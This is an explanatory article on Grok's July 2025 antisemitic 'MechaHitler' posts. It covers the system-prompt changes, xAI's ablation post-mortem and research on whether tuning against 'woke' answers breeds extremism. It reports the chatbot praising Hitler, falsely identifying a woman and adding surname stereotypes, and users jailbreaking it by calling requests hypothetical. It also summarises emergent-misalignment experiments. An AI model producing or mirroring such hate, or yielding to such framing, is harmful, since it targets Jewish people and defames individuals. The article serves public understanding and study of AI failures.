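# Grok's "MechaHitler" posts and the dispute over tuning AI against "woke" answers

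## What Grok posted in July 2025 and what had been changed

On 8 July 2025 the X account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI, posted a stream of antisemitic replies, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it released the first version of Grok that November. In March 2025 it merged with X, the social network that Musk had bought in 2022, then called Twitter. xAI has changed its name twice since the posts. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took it over in February 2026, and in October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026).

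Grok's July 2025 posts came from its public bot on X, which runs on separate instructions from the private app. People can question Grok privately in its app or on its website, or tag @grok in a post on X and get a public reply in the thread. Users often ask the bot "is this accurate?" or "is this real?", and many of its answers are under 450 characters, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the bot, dates its integration into X to 7 March 2025 and draws on a sample of 452,045 replies from the following twelve weeks. By May, X users were asking the bot to settle their arguments, as Platformer reported in *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

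A large language model, the kind of program behind Grok, writes by predicting one word after another. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company that dislikes the answers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or ratings. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new behaviour stays with the model wherever the company uses it. The company can also leave the weights alone and edit the system prompt. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (The Verge, 2025) describes the system prompt as a set of instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's messages. The company can rewrite or delete these instructions at any time.

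Editing a system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update, the programmer Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. But nobody can be sure how widely a sentence in the prompt will affect the chatbot's answers. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, doubted that models "precisely understand their system prompts" in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). They are still predicting the next word, he said, and the instructions are one more thing to predict from.

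### Musk's complaints before July

Musk has promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". He accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of building "woke AI" and promised that Grok would give unfiltered answers, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. In this dispute, "woke" is a hostile word for progressive views on subjects such as race, gender and social justice. Musk has also equated training an AI to be woke with training it to lie, which implies that moving a model away from progressive answers makes it more truthful.

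Soon after xAI opened Grok to paying X subscribers in December 2023, the researcher David Rozado gave it a political orientation test and found its answers left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT's. Musk promised immediate action to bring Grok closer to neutral. Platformer noted that in the spring of 2025 Grok was still posting answers on immigration and transgender issues that contradicted Musk's opinions. One answer called Musk "the top misinformation spreader on X", and in February 2025 xAI patched the model after users shared screenshots in which it named Musk and Donald Trump as people who deserved the death penalty.

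That same month users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking for approval, and that xAI had reverted it. In May the @grok bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim without evidence, in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review to modify the bot, according to DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so outsiders could read some of the July changes as they happened.

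The complaint that most closely preceded those changes was about political violence. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR reports that this has been true since at least 2001. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". He promised to retrain it and said a coming version would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and removing errors. On 21 June he asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in the training, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

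Many of the replies were false. Czopek found users claiming that Michelle Obama is a man, that exposure to second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios reported in *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* that others offered Holocaust denial. The request is good evidence of what Musk intended, but it does not establish that the model answering on X two weeks later had been trained on any of this material.

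### The changes of 4 to 7 July

On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference when they asked it questions. He did not specify in the announcement what xAI had improved.

The next change is much better documented, because xAI published it. At 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July the company added several lines to Grok's public system prompt, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025). For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, xAI told Grok to look for diverse sources representing all parties, and gave it two further instructions:

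- Grok should treat opinions taken from the media as biased.
- It should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they are "well substantiated".

Another line barred the bot from mentioning its instructions unless a user asked directly. The Verge and NPR date the additions to Sunday, while Hansen told Quiroz-Gutierrez they were made on Monday 7 July. Sunday is better supported because The Verge gives the time to the minute, but on either date the lines were in place before the worst of the posts.

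The wording is mild on its face. The second line requires substantiation, and neither line mentions Jews, Nazis or any other group. An update two months earlier had already told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Hansen judged the July version more aggressive, and it did go further, since it told Grok to assume a source was biased before reading it.

xAI disclosed another change only afterwards. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, which was 2 am on Tuesday in New York, it updated code that fed instructions to the @grok bot, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. This comes from the company's own statement, which Engadget quotes in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

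It is less clear whether the model itself had changed. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought the public was probably seeing a "soft launch" of Grok 4, which xAI was about to release. In Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Ringer called filters and prompt edits "Band-Aids" and expected that a repair would probably need retraining. Czopek attributes the posts to the older Grok 3. A new model would have new weights, so the published lines would be only part of what had changed.

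### The posts

Many of the posts no longer exist, so much of the record consists of screenshots. The mildest posts were partisan. When asked about electing more Democrats, Grok answered that it "would be detrimental", cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and mentioned "needed reforms like Project 2025", the foundation's plan for a Republican administration. Grok's answer on political violence also reversed. When the New York Times asked the question again after the prompt change, Grok replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

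Grok's posts that weekend varied in their political slant. On Saturday 5 July it posted several replies blaming Musk and Trump for part of the death toll in the Texas floods. It added the phrase "Facts over feelings" to its claim that their cuts to the weather services had delayed warnings.

On the same Saturday, Grok replied to a user who asked whether a particular group was responsible for the "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity" it had complained of in films. Grok said yes, writing that Jewish executives dominate the leadership of the big studios, and linked this to progressive content that some critics consider subversive. The claim is an old antisemitic trope in academic language. The reply appeared a day before xAI published the new lines, so those lines cannot explain it unless Grok was already running on them. The Verge said xAI might have made other changes that it did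 not publish.

By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was commenting on people's names. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had described the children who died at a Christian summer camp in the Texas floods as "future fascists". When shown a screenshot of a woman in a video, Grok identified her as the owner of an X account, accused her of celebrating the deaths and remarked on the surname with the words "every damn time", a phrase antisemites use to suggest that Jews are to blame for whatever has gone wrong. When users asked what it meant, Grok replied that the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and followed up with stereotypes. The identification was apparently false. NPR found what looked like the same video on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and the X account seemed to have no connection with the woman in it. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council noted that Grok had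 used the phrase hundreds of times, Axios reported.

A user then wanted to know who from 20th-century history could best "deal with this problem", and Grok named Adolf Hitler. When asked why Hitler would be effective, it approvingly described the measures of the Holocaust, including the camps. In other replies it called itself "MechaHitler", after a robotic Hitler in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and later described its use of the name as "pure satire". Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives. According to Engadget, some of the replies contained Nazi references that no user had asked for. The bot told those who objected that "truth ain't always comfy".

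### Deletion, suspension and apology

xAI reacted within the day. It removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt on Tuesday, and that afternoon the bot stopped giving text answers in public. For a while it produced only images, and then not even those. At around 6 pm Eastern time, which is when the 16 hours of the overnight update ran out, Grok's account called the earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. About an hour later it announced that xAI was removing the "inappropriate posts" and had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". A ban of that sort works on the output. It blocks a reply after the model has written it, and leaves untouched whatever made the model write it.

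The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation that had defended Musk earlier in the year, called the posts "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok. Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X on Wednesday morning and did not say whether the posts had influenced her decision. Musk wrote the same day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI went ahead with the already planned launch of Grok 4.

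xAI issued a fuller statement late on Friday 11 July, which Ha (2025) reported the next day in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*. "We deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced," it said. xAI attributed the behaviour to old, "deprecated" instructions that the overnight update had brought back by mistake, and said it had removed them and reworked the system. It also published a new system prompt for Grok.

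On 8 July, xAI removed a line from Grok's prompt that told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, so long as they were well substantiated. Soon after Grok 4 launched, MediaPost found that the instruction was back in the published prompt, as it reported in *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. The prompt also included a new instruction that Grok's answers should come from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

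## Whether users or instructions caused the posts

On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been too compliant and "too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially", and that xAI was addressing the problem, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Blames X's Antisemitic AI Meltdown on Grok*. Soon afterwards he blamed "a system prompt regression" for letting people manipulate it, PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reported. A regression is a fault introduced by a change to software, so he was now blaming both hostile users and a mistake in the instructions.

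### The case for manipulation

*MechaHitler*, a video by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and campaigns on AI risk, traces the "Cindy Steinberg" exchange to a troll account that posted at about 8 am Pacific time on 8 July about the flood deaths. According to the video, whoever ran the account had chosen a stolen profile photo and a Jewish-sounding surname, and wrote posts meant to spread by making people angry. After Grok remarked on the surname, screenshots drew in more people who wanted to see what else it would write. NPR reported that the question about which historical figure should "deal with this problem" appeared under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right social network Gab. Torba had just written that "incredible things are happening".

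Some of these users provoked Grok deliberately. The name "MechaHitler" came from an account whose owner had posted for years about breaking chatbots until "we get her back". "Her" was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had baited into praising Hitler within a day of its launch in 2016. Others asked Grok for violent sexual stories about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator. Grok refused until they called the scene hypothetical, which is a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safety training.

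Screenshots also give a distorted sample, because users could try as often as they liked and only the outrageous replies spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, agreed that the examples, including those he reproduced, were cherry-picked and partly engineered. He added that a message to Grok can carry instructions that the model receives but a reader of the screenshot cannot see. Nobody can rule this out for any particular reply. On the same day it praised Hitler, Grok also called him a genocidal monster in reply to a user's follow-up, and that answer did not go viral.

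Some larger-scale evidence supports the manipulation view. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers more than a million posts from conversations with the bot between March and early October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Three annotators read all 366 and found that the toxicity was rarely unprompted. Usually a user had told Grok to play a character, or had sworn at it and received the same language back.

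But the dataset is a poor guide to 8 July. The classifier found no identity attacks in seven months that included Grok's attacks on Jews. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst posts before they collected them, and they halved their sampling rate in July. A classifier could also easily miss a coded phrase like "every damn time".

### xAI's post-mortem

In its statement of 11 July, xAI blamed the old instructions that the overnight update had restored. They stayed live until xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 pm Pacific time on 8 July, citing "increased abusive usage". The company called the fault "independent of the underlying language model" and said that no other service running on a Grok model was affected.

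To find out which of the restored lines mattered, xAI ran ablations. In an ablation, engineers take out one part of a system, run it again on the same input and see whether the unwanted behaviour stops. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the result on his blog, with the comment that xAI was "presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". The company blamed three lines:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
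- It should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- It should "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and avoid repeating what the post already contained.

Only the line about political correctness is anti-"woke" tuning. The lines about tone and engagement are instructions to match the thread and hold its readers' interest, whatever their politics. In a thread full of neo-Nazis, that means writing something neo-Nazis will enjoy. The company's account therefore includes both an instruction to offend the politically correct and Musk's complaint about Grok's compliance.

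xAI did not give them equal attention. It said the lines had led Grok to set aside its "core values" for the sake of an engaging reply, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. It singled out the instruction on tone and context for making Grok follow earlier posts when it should have refused. It described no separate effect of the line about political correctness, although it had listed that line among the culprits.

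The restored instructions also told Grok to be "maximally based", internet slang for holding unpopular opinions without apology, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and not to include links or citations. Unlike the line published on 6 July, the restored line about offending people did not require claims to be well substantiated. In its forum post *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, 80,000 Hours described the accidental prompt as "surprisingly similar to the intended one". An accident may explain how the old lines went live, but somebody at xAI had written them, and the company had deliberately adopted a milder version of the same idea a day earlier.

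### What the critics answered

The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had started some of the antisemitic exchanges without prompting. If he is right, mirroring users' bigotry cannot fully explain the posts, because users had not expressed any in those threads.

The first Steinberg reply supports him. According to eWeek, a user had asked Grok only to identify the person in a screenshot, and Grok added the remark about the surname. The Steinberg account's posts were meant to provoke, but they were hostile to white people, not to Jews. Unless another post in the thread had already made the antisemitic joke, Grok introduced it. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reported that Grok then brought up Steinberg in other conversations where nobody had mentioned her. Another example in the article is weaker. Grok used "88", a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", without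 being asked to, but a user in that thread had already requested a joke about the Holocaust.

Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who once worked at Twitter, thought Musk was partly right. He told Engadget for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that jailbreaking is real and hard to prevent, but that it did not fully explain the range of pro-Nazi replies.

Other critics asked why xAI had not caught the problem beforehand. On 21 July a bipartisan group of senators and House members wrote to Musk that there were "clear and significant gaps" in xAI's review before release. The letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025) published, states that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. The signatories asked Musk to tell them by 11 August what tests xAI runs before it updates Grok, whether any of them cover antisemitism, and whether the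 May and July updates had shown warning signs.

A former xAI employee gave The Irish Times (2025) a similar account, saying that staff were trying to force Grok towards a particular view "without sufficient safety testing", probably under time pressure from Musk. The newspaper also quoted the law professor James Grimmelmann, who said that Grok was "badly tuned" whatever the exact cause. As a remedy, the newspaper pointed to regression testing, in which engineers rerun a fixed set of old cases after every code change to catch anything it has broken.

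xAI said that it does test the bot before releasing changes, including against the range of "personas on X". That ought to include trolls. It did not say whether the update of 7 July had gone through those tests. The senators' questions concern the release that Musk announced on 4 July, and on xAI's account even a thorough test of that release would have missed a fault that arrived three days later. The check that mattered was the one on the overnight update.

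### Separating the two causes

The best evidence that the instructions mattered comes from Poland, where the overnight update went live at 8 am on Tuesday. On Monday, according to 80,000 Hours, Grok had answered questions about Polish politics neutrally, even when users worded them provocatively. When Polish users asked about politics again on Tuesday morning, it replied with vulgar abuse of the politician Roman Giertych, beginning with the word "Exactly". The instructions had changed overnight, but the users were much the same. The evidence is limited to a handful of examples that 80,000 Hours chose for its video, but the change came hours before the Steinberg account posted its bait.

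The timing also gives some support to Musk's side, because the best-known praise of Hitler came only after people had started trying to get it. The Steinberg posts came nine hours after the update. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on Grok's new slant, published minutes before those posts, contained complaints about a partisan bot that cited the Heritage Foundation. But most Americans had been asleep for much of those nine hours, so the delay proves little.

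A fair test would be to send Grok the same requests with and without the restored lines. The table lists what is publicly known about the Steinberg case.

| Request | Without the restored lines | With the restored lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user: who is the woman in this screenshot? | No public evidence | Evidence: Grok named her and added the remark about her surname |
| Hostile user: which historical figure should "deal with this problem"? | No public evidence | Evidence: Grok named Adolf Hitler |

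The column for the restored lines shows that a hostile request made the answer worse, but that an ordinary one was enough to get an antisemitic answer. The other column is empty because nobody had put these questions to the bot before the update. xAI may well have the missing results, because it said it deleted the lines and then simulated the offending threads again to confirm that the problem was fixed. Its statement includes none of the replies.

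Even so, it can be true both that users provoked the posts and that the instructions allowed them, because a reply depends on the instructions and the thread together. An instruction to reflect a post's tone does no harm when the post is a question about baseball, and a troll's question does little harm if the bot declines it. But when a bot with that instruction answers a troll, it repeats the troll's extremism under its own name, so removing either the instruction or the question might have prevented the reply. Hostile users help explain which subjects Grok became extreme about, but they don't explain well why it happened on Tuesday, since they were also on X on Monday.

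Grok's private app reportedly behaved normally throughout. Mowshowitz noted this on 9 July, and it fits xAI's claim that no other service was affected. This narrows the cause to something particular to the public bot, but that could be either users or instructions, because the app had neither the restored lines nor the public threads full of strangers. The model could also be the cause if xAI was running a newer one on X than in the app. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Max Read relays a reason to suspect this, from Wyatt Walls, who tests language models. Early in the episode Grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to often look up Musk's opinions before giving its own.

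### The line that came back

Many people first blamed the published instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Mowshowitz doubted that it was enough to cause the posts. He was "very confident" that adding it to the system prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing like this. Messing did not think it explained the posts either. If that one line was all that had kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, it would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Both men spoke before xAI disclosed the restored instructions, so their doubts apply only to the published line.

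xAI then ran something like an experiment on the question, presumably without meaning to, when it deleted the line and brought it back. The Decoder dates the return to 15 July. A stricter version, which required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", was already in the revised prompt that xAI released after its apology, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

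No comparable outbreak seems to have followed in the next few months. 80,000 Hours covers Grok's problems into August and reports other scandals, but no second episode of praise for Hitler. Willison recorded the closest case, which xAI admitted on 15 July. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the web, found the viral meme and answered "MechaHitler".

This suggests that the published line was not enough to cause the posts on its own, but the evidence is weaker because xAI had made other changes too. It had announced that it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted it, and the revised prompt told Grok not to engage directly when it detected provocation. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias in language models, reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that contains both the old permission and an instruction to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar" earlier posts by Grok. The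 permission could have been just as risky as before, with the new safeguards preventing similar posts.

Another published change may have mattered more. Walls pointed out that two days before the incident, xAI had made a much larger edit that removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and web search results. A bot that relies on X posts would adopt users' claims even without an instruction to copy their tone. 80,000 Hours suggests that this could have created a loop, in which Grok searched X, found screenshots of itself praising Hitler and used them as a guide to its own character. xAI has not confirmed that this happened on 8 July, but the surname answer a week later was produced in this way.

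Musk soon cast doubt on the idea that instructions were the whole problem. A few hours after the bot came back, he announced that xAI was giving up on fixing it through the system prompt. He said he had spent several hours trying and could not stop the extremism without making Grok "woke" again. If a few stray lines in the prompt had been the only fault, deleting them should have been enough.

Outsiders could not rerun xAI's ablations. They can test published system prompts on Grok through xAI's paid API, as the New York Times later did to measure its political slant. But the restored lines reached the bot through private code, X had deleted many of the threads, and the search results from that day are gone. xAI did not report how many trials it ran, or whether any of the three lines caused the behaviour on its own. Its ablations also varied only the instructions, not the model's weights,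 so they could show which lines triggered the behaviour in this version of Grok, but not whether a model with different training would have ignored them.

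## Whether tuning against "woke" answers pushes a model toward extremism

xAI's ablations linked the posts to three restored lines, but they left open why this particular model turned those lines into praise of Hitler. Many commentators suspected anti-"woke" tuning. They disagreed about whether such tuning tends to produce extremism or whether xAI had just done it badly.

### Overshoot, bad workmanship or success

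The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard* that developers cannot choose a model's traits one at a time. Before a company turns a base model into an assistant, the model has learned from text by all sorts of people. Further training and the system prompt narrow this range to one recognisable character, and traits that often occur together in the text tend to appear together in that character. A company that trains for mildly right-wing answers may therefore get far-right ones as well.

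Goedecke compared Grok with Google's Gemini image generator, which drew black Nazis in February 2024 because Google had pushed it so hard towards diversity. The executive order on "woke" AI uses the same example. Google had not wanted such pictures, so the case shows that a correction can overshoot. It is weaker evidence that traits cluster, because Gemini only applied diversity in the wrong place. To explain Grok's posts, distrust of progressive opinion would have to lie close to antisemitism within the model.

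He bet that the cause was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they rate highly. He thought the posts were too extreme for a system prompt to have produced. But he wrote this before xAI disclosed the restored instructions. He also guessed that the prompt mentioned "MechaHitler", but the name came from a user.

An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon thought that a company could move a model to the right, but that it would take considerable effort. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, roon said the assistant character fits most naturally with authoritative text such as Wikipedia and news articles, which roon called left-liberal. According to roon, a prompt demanding right-wing answers leaves the tendencies learned from that text in place and produces a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions".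 Roon thought it better to fine-tune the model on thousands of carefully written "tasteful responses to touchy questions".

Mowshowitz called the failure a "Skill Issue" and "highly avoidable", though he expected companies to keep repeating it. He also described how careless tuning could go wrong. If a company gets a model to believe people who hint at things they know they shouldn't say, and also to state every implication of its beliefs, the model will say those things outright. It will then predict what kind of writer says them and continue in that writer's style.

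Surnames may be especially likely to prompt extremist answers. The newsletter writer Byrne Hobart remarked in the same exchange that people seldom write down that an author's surname made no difference to them. Text connecting surnames with opinions therefore over-represents people who hate the group those surnames are associated with, and an unrestrained model would draw on that text.

James Medlock, a commentator on X, saw the episode as "a case of succeeding at alignment, given Elon's posts", rather than as a missed target. In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman complained more broadly that American conservatives call anyone to their left a communist while their own party has become extremist. If the target was already extreme, Grok's posts can be explained without assuming that the tuning overshot it.

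Medlock's remark fits the direction of Musk's complaints, but little of what xAI did next. The company deleted the posts and apologised, and Musk said he had spent hours trying to stop them. Goedecke took the deletions as a sign that the posts were a mistake, though he allowed that Musk's own opinions might be more extreme than Grok's. That same weekend, Grok had also blamed Musk for deaths in the Texas floods, which Musk is unlikely to have wanted.

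### The case for rebalancing

Defenders of rebalancing begin their argument with how models answer before anyone corrects them. Rozado, who had tested Grok early on, later measured 24 models, including Grok, and published the results in 2024. AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024) summarised the answers as largely "Progressive", "Democratic" and "Green".

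Tests of this kind give a model a questionnaire, which few users ever do, so a later study asked people to judge ordinary answers. According to Stanford's business school, researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the replies. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. One of the researchers wrote in *AI's Political Architecture*, published in the newsletter freesystems, that people had judged Grok the most left-wing.

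Musk blamed Grok's training data because it came from the internet, which he said was "overrun with woke nonsense", TechCentral reported. His rivals also accept that a political lean is a defect. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* starts from the position that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", and describes an automated test for tracking such bias.

This is a good argument that correcting a political lean is legitimate, but it doesn't show which answers need correcting, because an answer can sound left-wing and be true. Grok's answer on political violence, which Musk complained about in June 2025, was accurate, for example. If a company has raters judge answers only for slant, it may train the model to stop giving accurate answers as well as biased ones.

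### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that narrow training can lead to extremism comes from an experiment with computer code. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. They fine-tuned a chat model on thousands of coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave deceptive advice, suggested that people should be slaves to AIs, or praised Nazis.

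They called this emergent misalignment. The usual explanation is that the model learns the intention behind the examples as well as the flawed code, since only a malicious or reckless programmer would hand over such code without a warning. Becoming malicious in general makes the flawed answers more likely, just as becoming malicious only about code does, so training can reinforce either change. A control experiment supports this explanation. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code without behaving badly on other topics.

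One reader of the Grok posts joked that xAI "must have trained the new Grok on insecure code". Mowshowitz thought some kind of fine-tuning was the natural first guess, but he raised emergent misalignment only as a possibility. In Grok's case, emergent misalignment would mean that xAI fine-tuned the model on answers meant to offend progressives, and the model inferred what kind of person writes them and then behaved like that person on every subject.

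The idea that tuning against "woke" answers pushes a model toward extremism is conjecture. xAI says the fault was independent of the underlying model, and it has not published the training data that would let anyone check. Aaron Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, notes that outsiders don't know whether xAI used Musk's "divisive facts" in training. The analogy with training a model on insecure code is also imperfect, because secretly insecure code harms the person who asked for it, while a conservative answer about tax policy harms nobody.

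### Experiments with political training data

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether harmless political material has a similar effect. They wrote 200 questions about economics and prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each, in dry academic prose without slurs or conspiracy theories. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation filters. They then fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked the copies about other subjects.

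The copies trained on right-leaning economics moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even holidays and food, while those trained on left-leaning economics moved to the left by about the same amount. The right-trained models also became more likely to choose "right" when asked which way to turn at a fork in the road.

Some answers went well beyond changed opinions. When the model with right-leaning economics training was asked what it thought about Black people, its answer attributed remaining disparities mainly to "differences in acquired skills and preferences". An answer from a variant trained on ordinary business and finance questions said the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, "hit a nerve". An answer from the left-trained model said redistributing power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it.

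To measure this, Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts that probed for hard-right views and 85 for hard-left ones. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how extreme it was.

| Fine-tuning data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Pseudoscience about food safety | 0.63 | 0.60 |

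Training on right-leaning economics made the model more extreme on both hard-right and hard-left prompts, with a slightly larger effect on the hard-left ones. This looks more like a general loss of resistance to extreme requests than a political shift. The pseudoscience data, which had no obvious politics, did far more damage.

Many of those prompts pushed for an extreme answer, as trolls did with Grok, so Graham and colleagues looked separately at eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" The original model never gave an extreme answer to these. The copy trained on right-leaning economics gave one 28% of the time, and a copy trained to talk about music like a conservative country fan gave one 51% of the time. These results are the closest experimental parallel to Grok's unprompted remark about a Jewish surname.

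The experiment found real extremism, which supports Goedecke's idea that traits cluster, but it also gives roon some support. When Graham and colleagues mixed the right-leaning economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, a significant shift remained in only two of ten subject areas. The left-leaning model still showed a significant shift in all ten, at about half the size. Rewriting the answers in a chatbot's usual friendly tone also weakened the effect. The spread was smaller in Google's open model Gemma 3, so its size depends on the model as well as the data.

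They also compared training with prompting by putting five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt. This reproduced most of the shift on economics. On other subjects the right-leaning examples had little effect, and prompting fell furthest behind fine-tuning where safety training would normally suppress the answer. This fits Goedecke's and Mowshowitz's earlier doubts that a prompt alone could make a well-trained model talk like Grok. But five polite answers about economics are a much gentler prompt than an order to offend people and copy the tone of a thread.

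Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset doesn't always change a model's other answers so predictably. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The only question in the training data was "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy was trained on 99 examples that named teams from the American South, and the other on 98 examples that named teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, and asked both to rate, from 0 to 9, their support for nine political positions or concerns.

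Both copies changed in much the same way. Their answers were more supportive of gun rights than the original model's, a conservative shift, and also more supportive of abortion, a liberal one. The original almost always gave gay marriage a 9, while both copies occasionally gave it a 1. Both often gave ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, a 0 where the original gave it a 5.

Terry could not explain the pattern. The examples may have taught the models to have opinions at all, since the original model usually denied having any. The models may also have become less coherent. When asked to explain why it gave abortion a 9, the coastal model once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry found that the models' opinions had changed, some of them greatly, but did not test for hate speech.

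Neither experiment reproduces what xAI did. Both used a few hundred examples at most, while a company training a commercial model combines far more material. The experiments make it plausible that anti-"woke" fine-tuning could cause extremism, but also suggest that left-leaning or apolitical data can do the same.

### What is known about Grok's tuning

Some evidence about Grok's training comes from documents that Business Insider obtained and reported on in February 2025. According to Snoswell's summary, xAI told its "AI tutors", the people who review and rate Grok's answers, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to the documents, Grok should also not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but it should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

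This shows that xAI's concern with "woke" answers had reached the people who shaped the model five months before the Hitler posts, but not how many answers they changed or in what direction. A rater could follow all these instructions and produce the tasteful data roon had in mind.

The New York Times measured the effect of Grok's system prompts by asking it 41 political questions through xAI's API, under the prompts xAI had used at different dates. The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData quotes.

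Individual answers could change abruptly. The Decoder reported that Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite" under the 8 July prompt, but called the idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two under the 11 July prompt. New England Public Media (2025), citing the Times, reports that after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's preoccupations.

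The Times also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. What the tutors taught Grok did not produce strongly right-wing opinions without those instructions. This is evidence against the fine-tuning hypothesis if the model the Times tested was similar to the one answering on X on 8 July.

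The prompt of 11 July moved Grok's survey answers further right than earlier prompts had, yet no comparable series of extremist posts followed. This also weighs against the idea that Grok posted Nazi content because it had moved too far right, though xAI's new safeguards may explain why there was no repeat.

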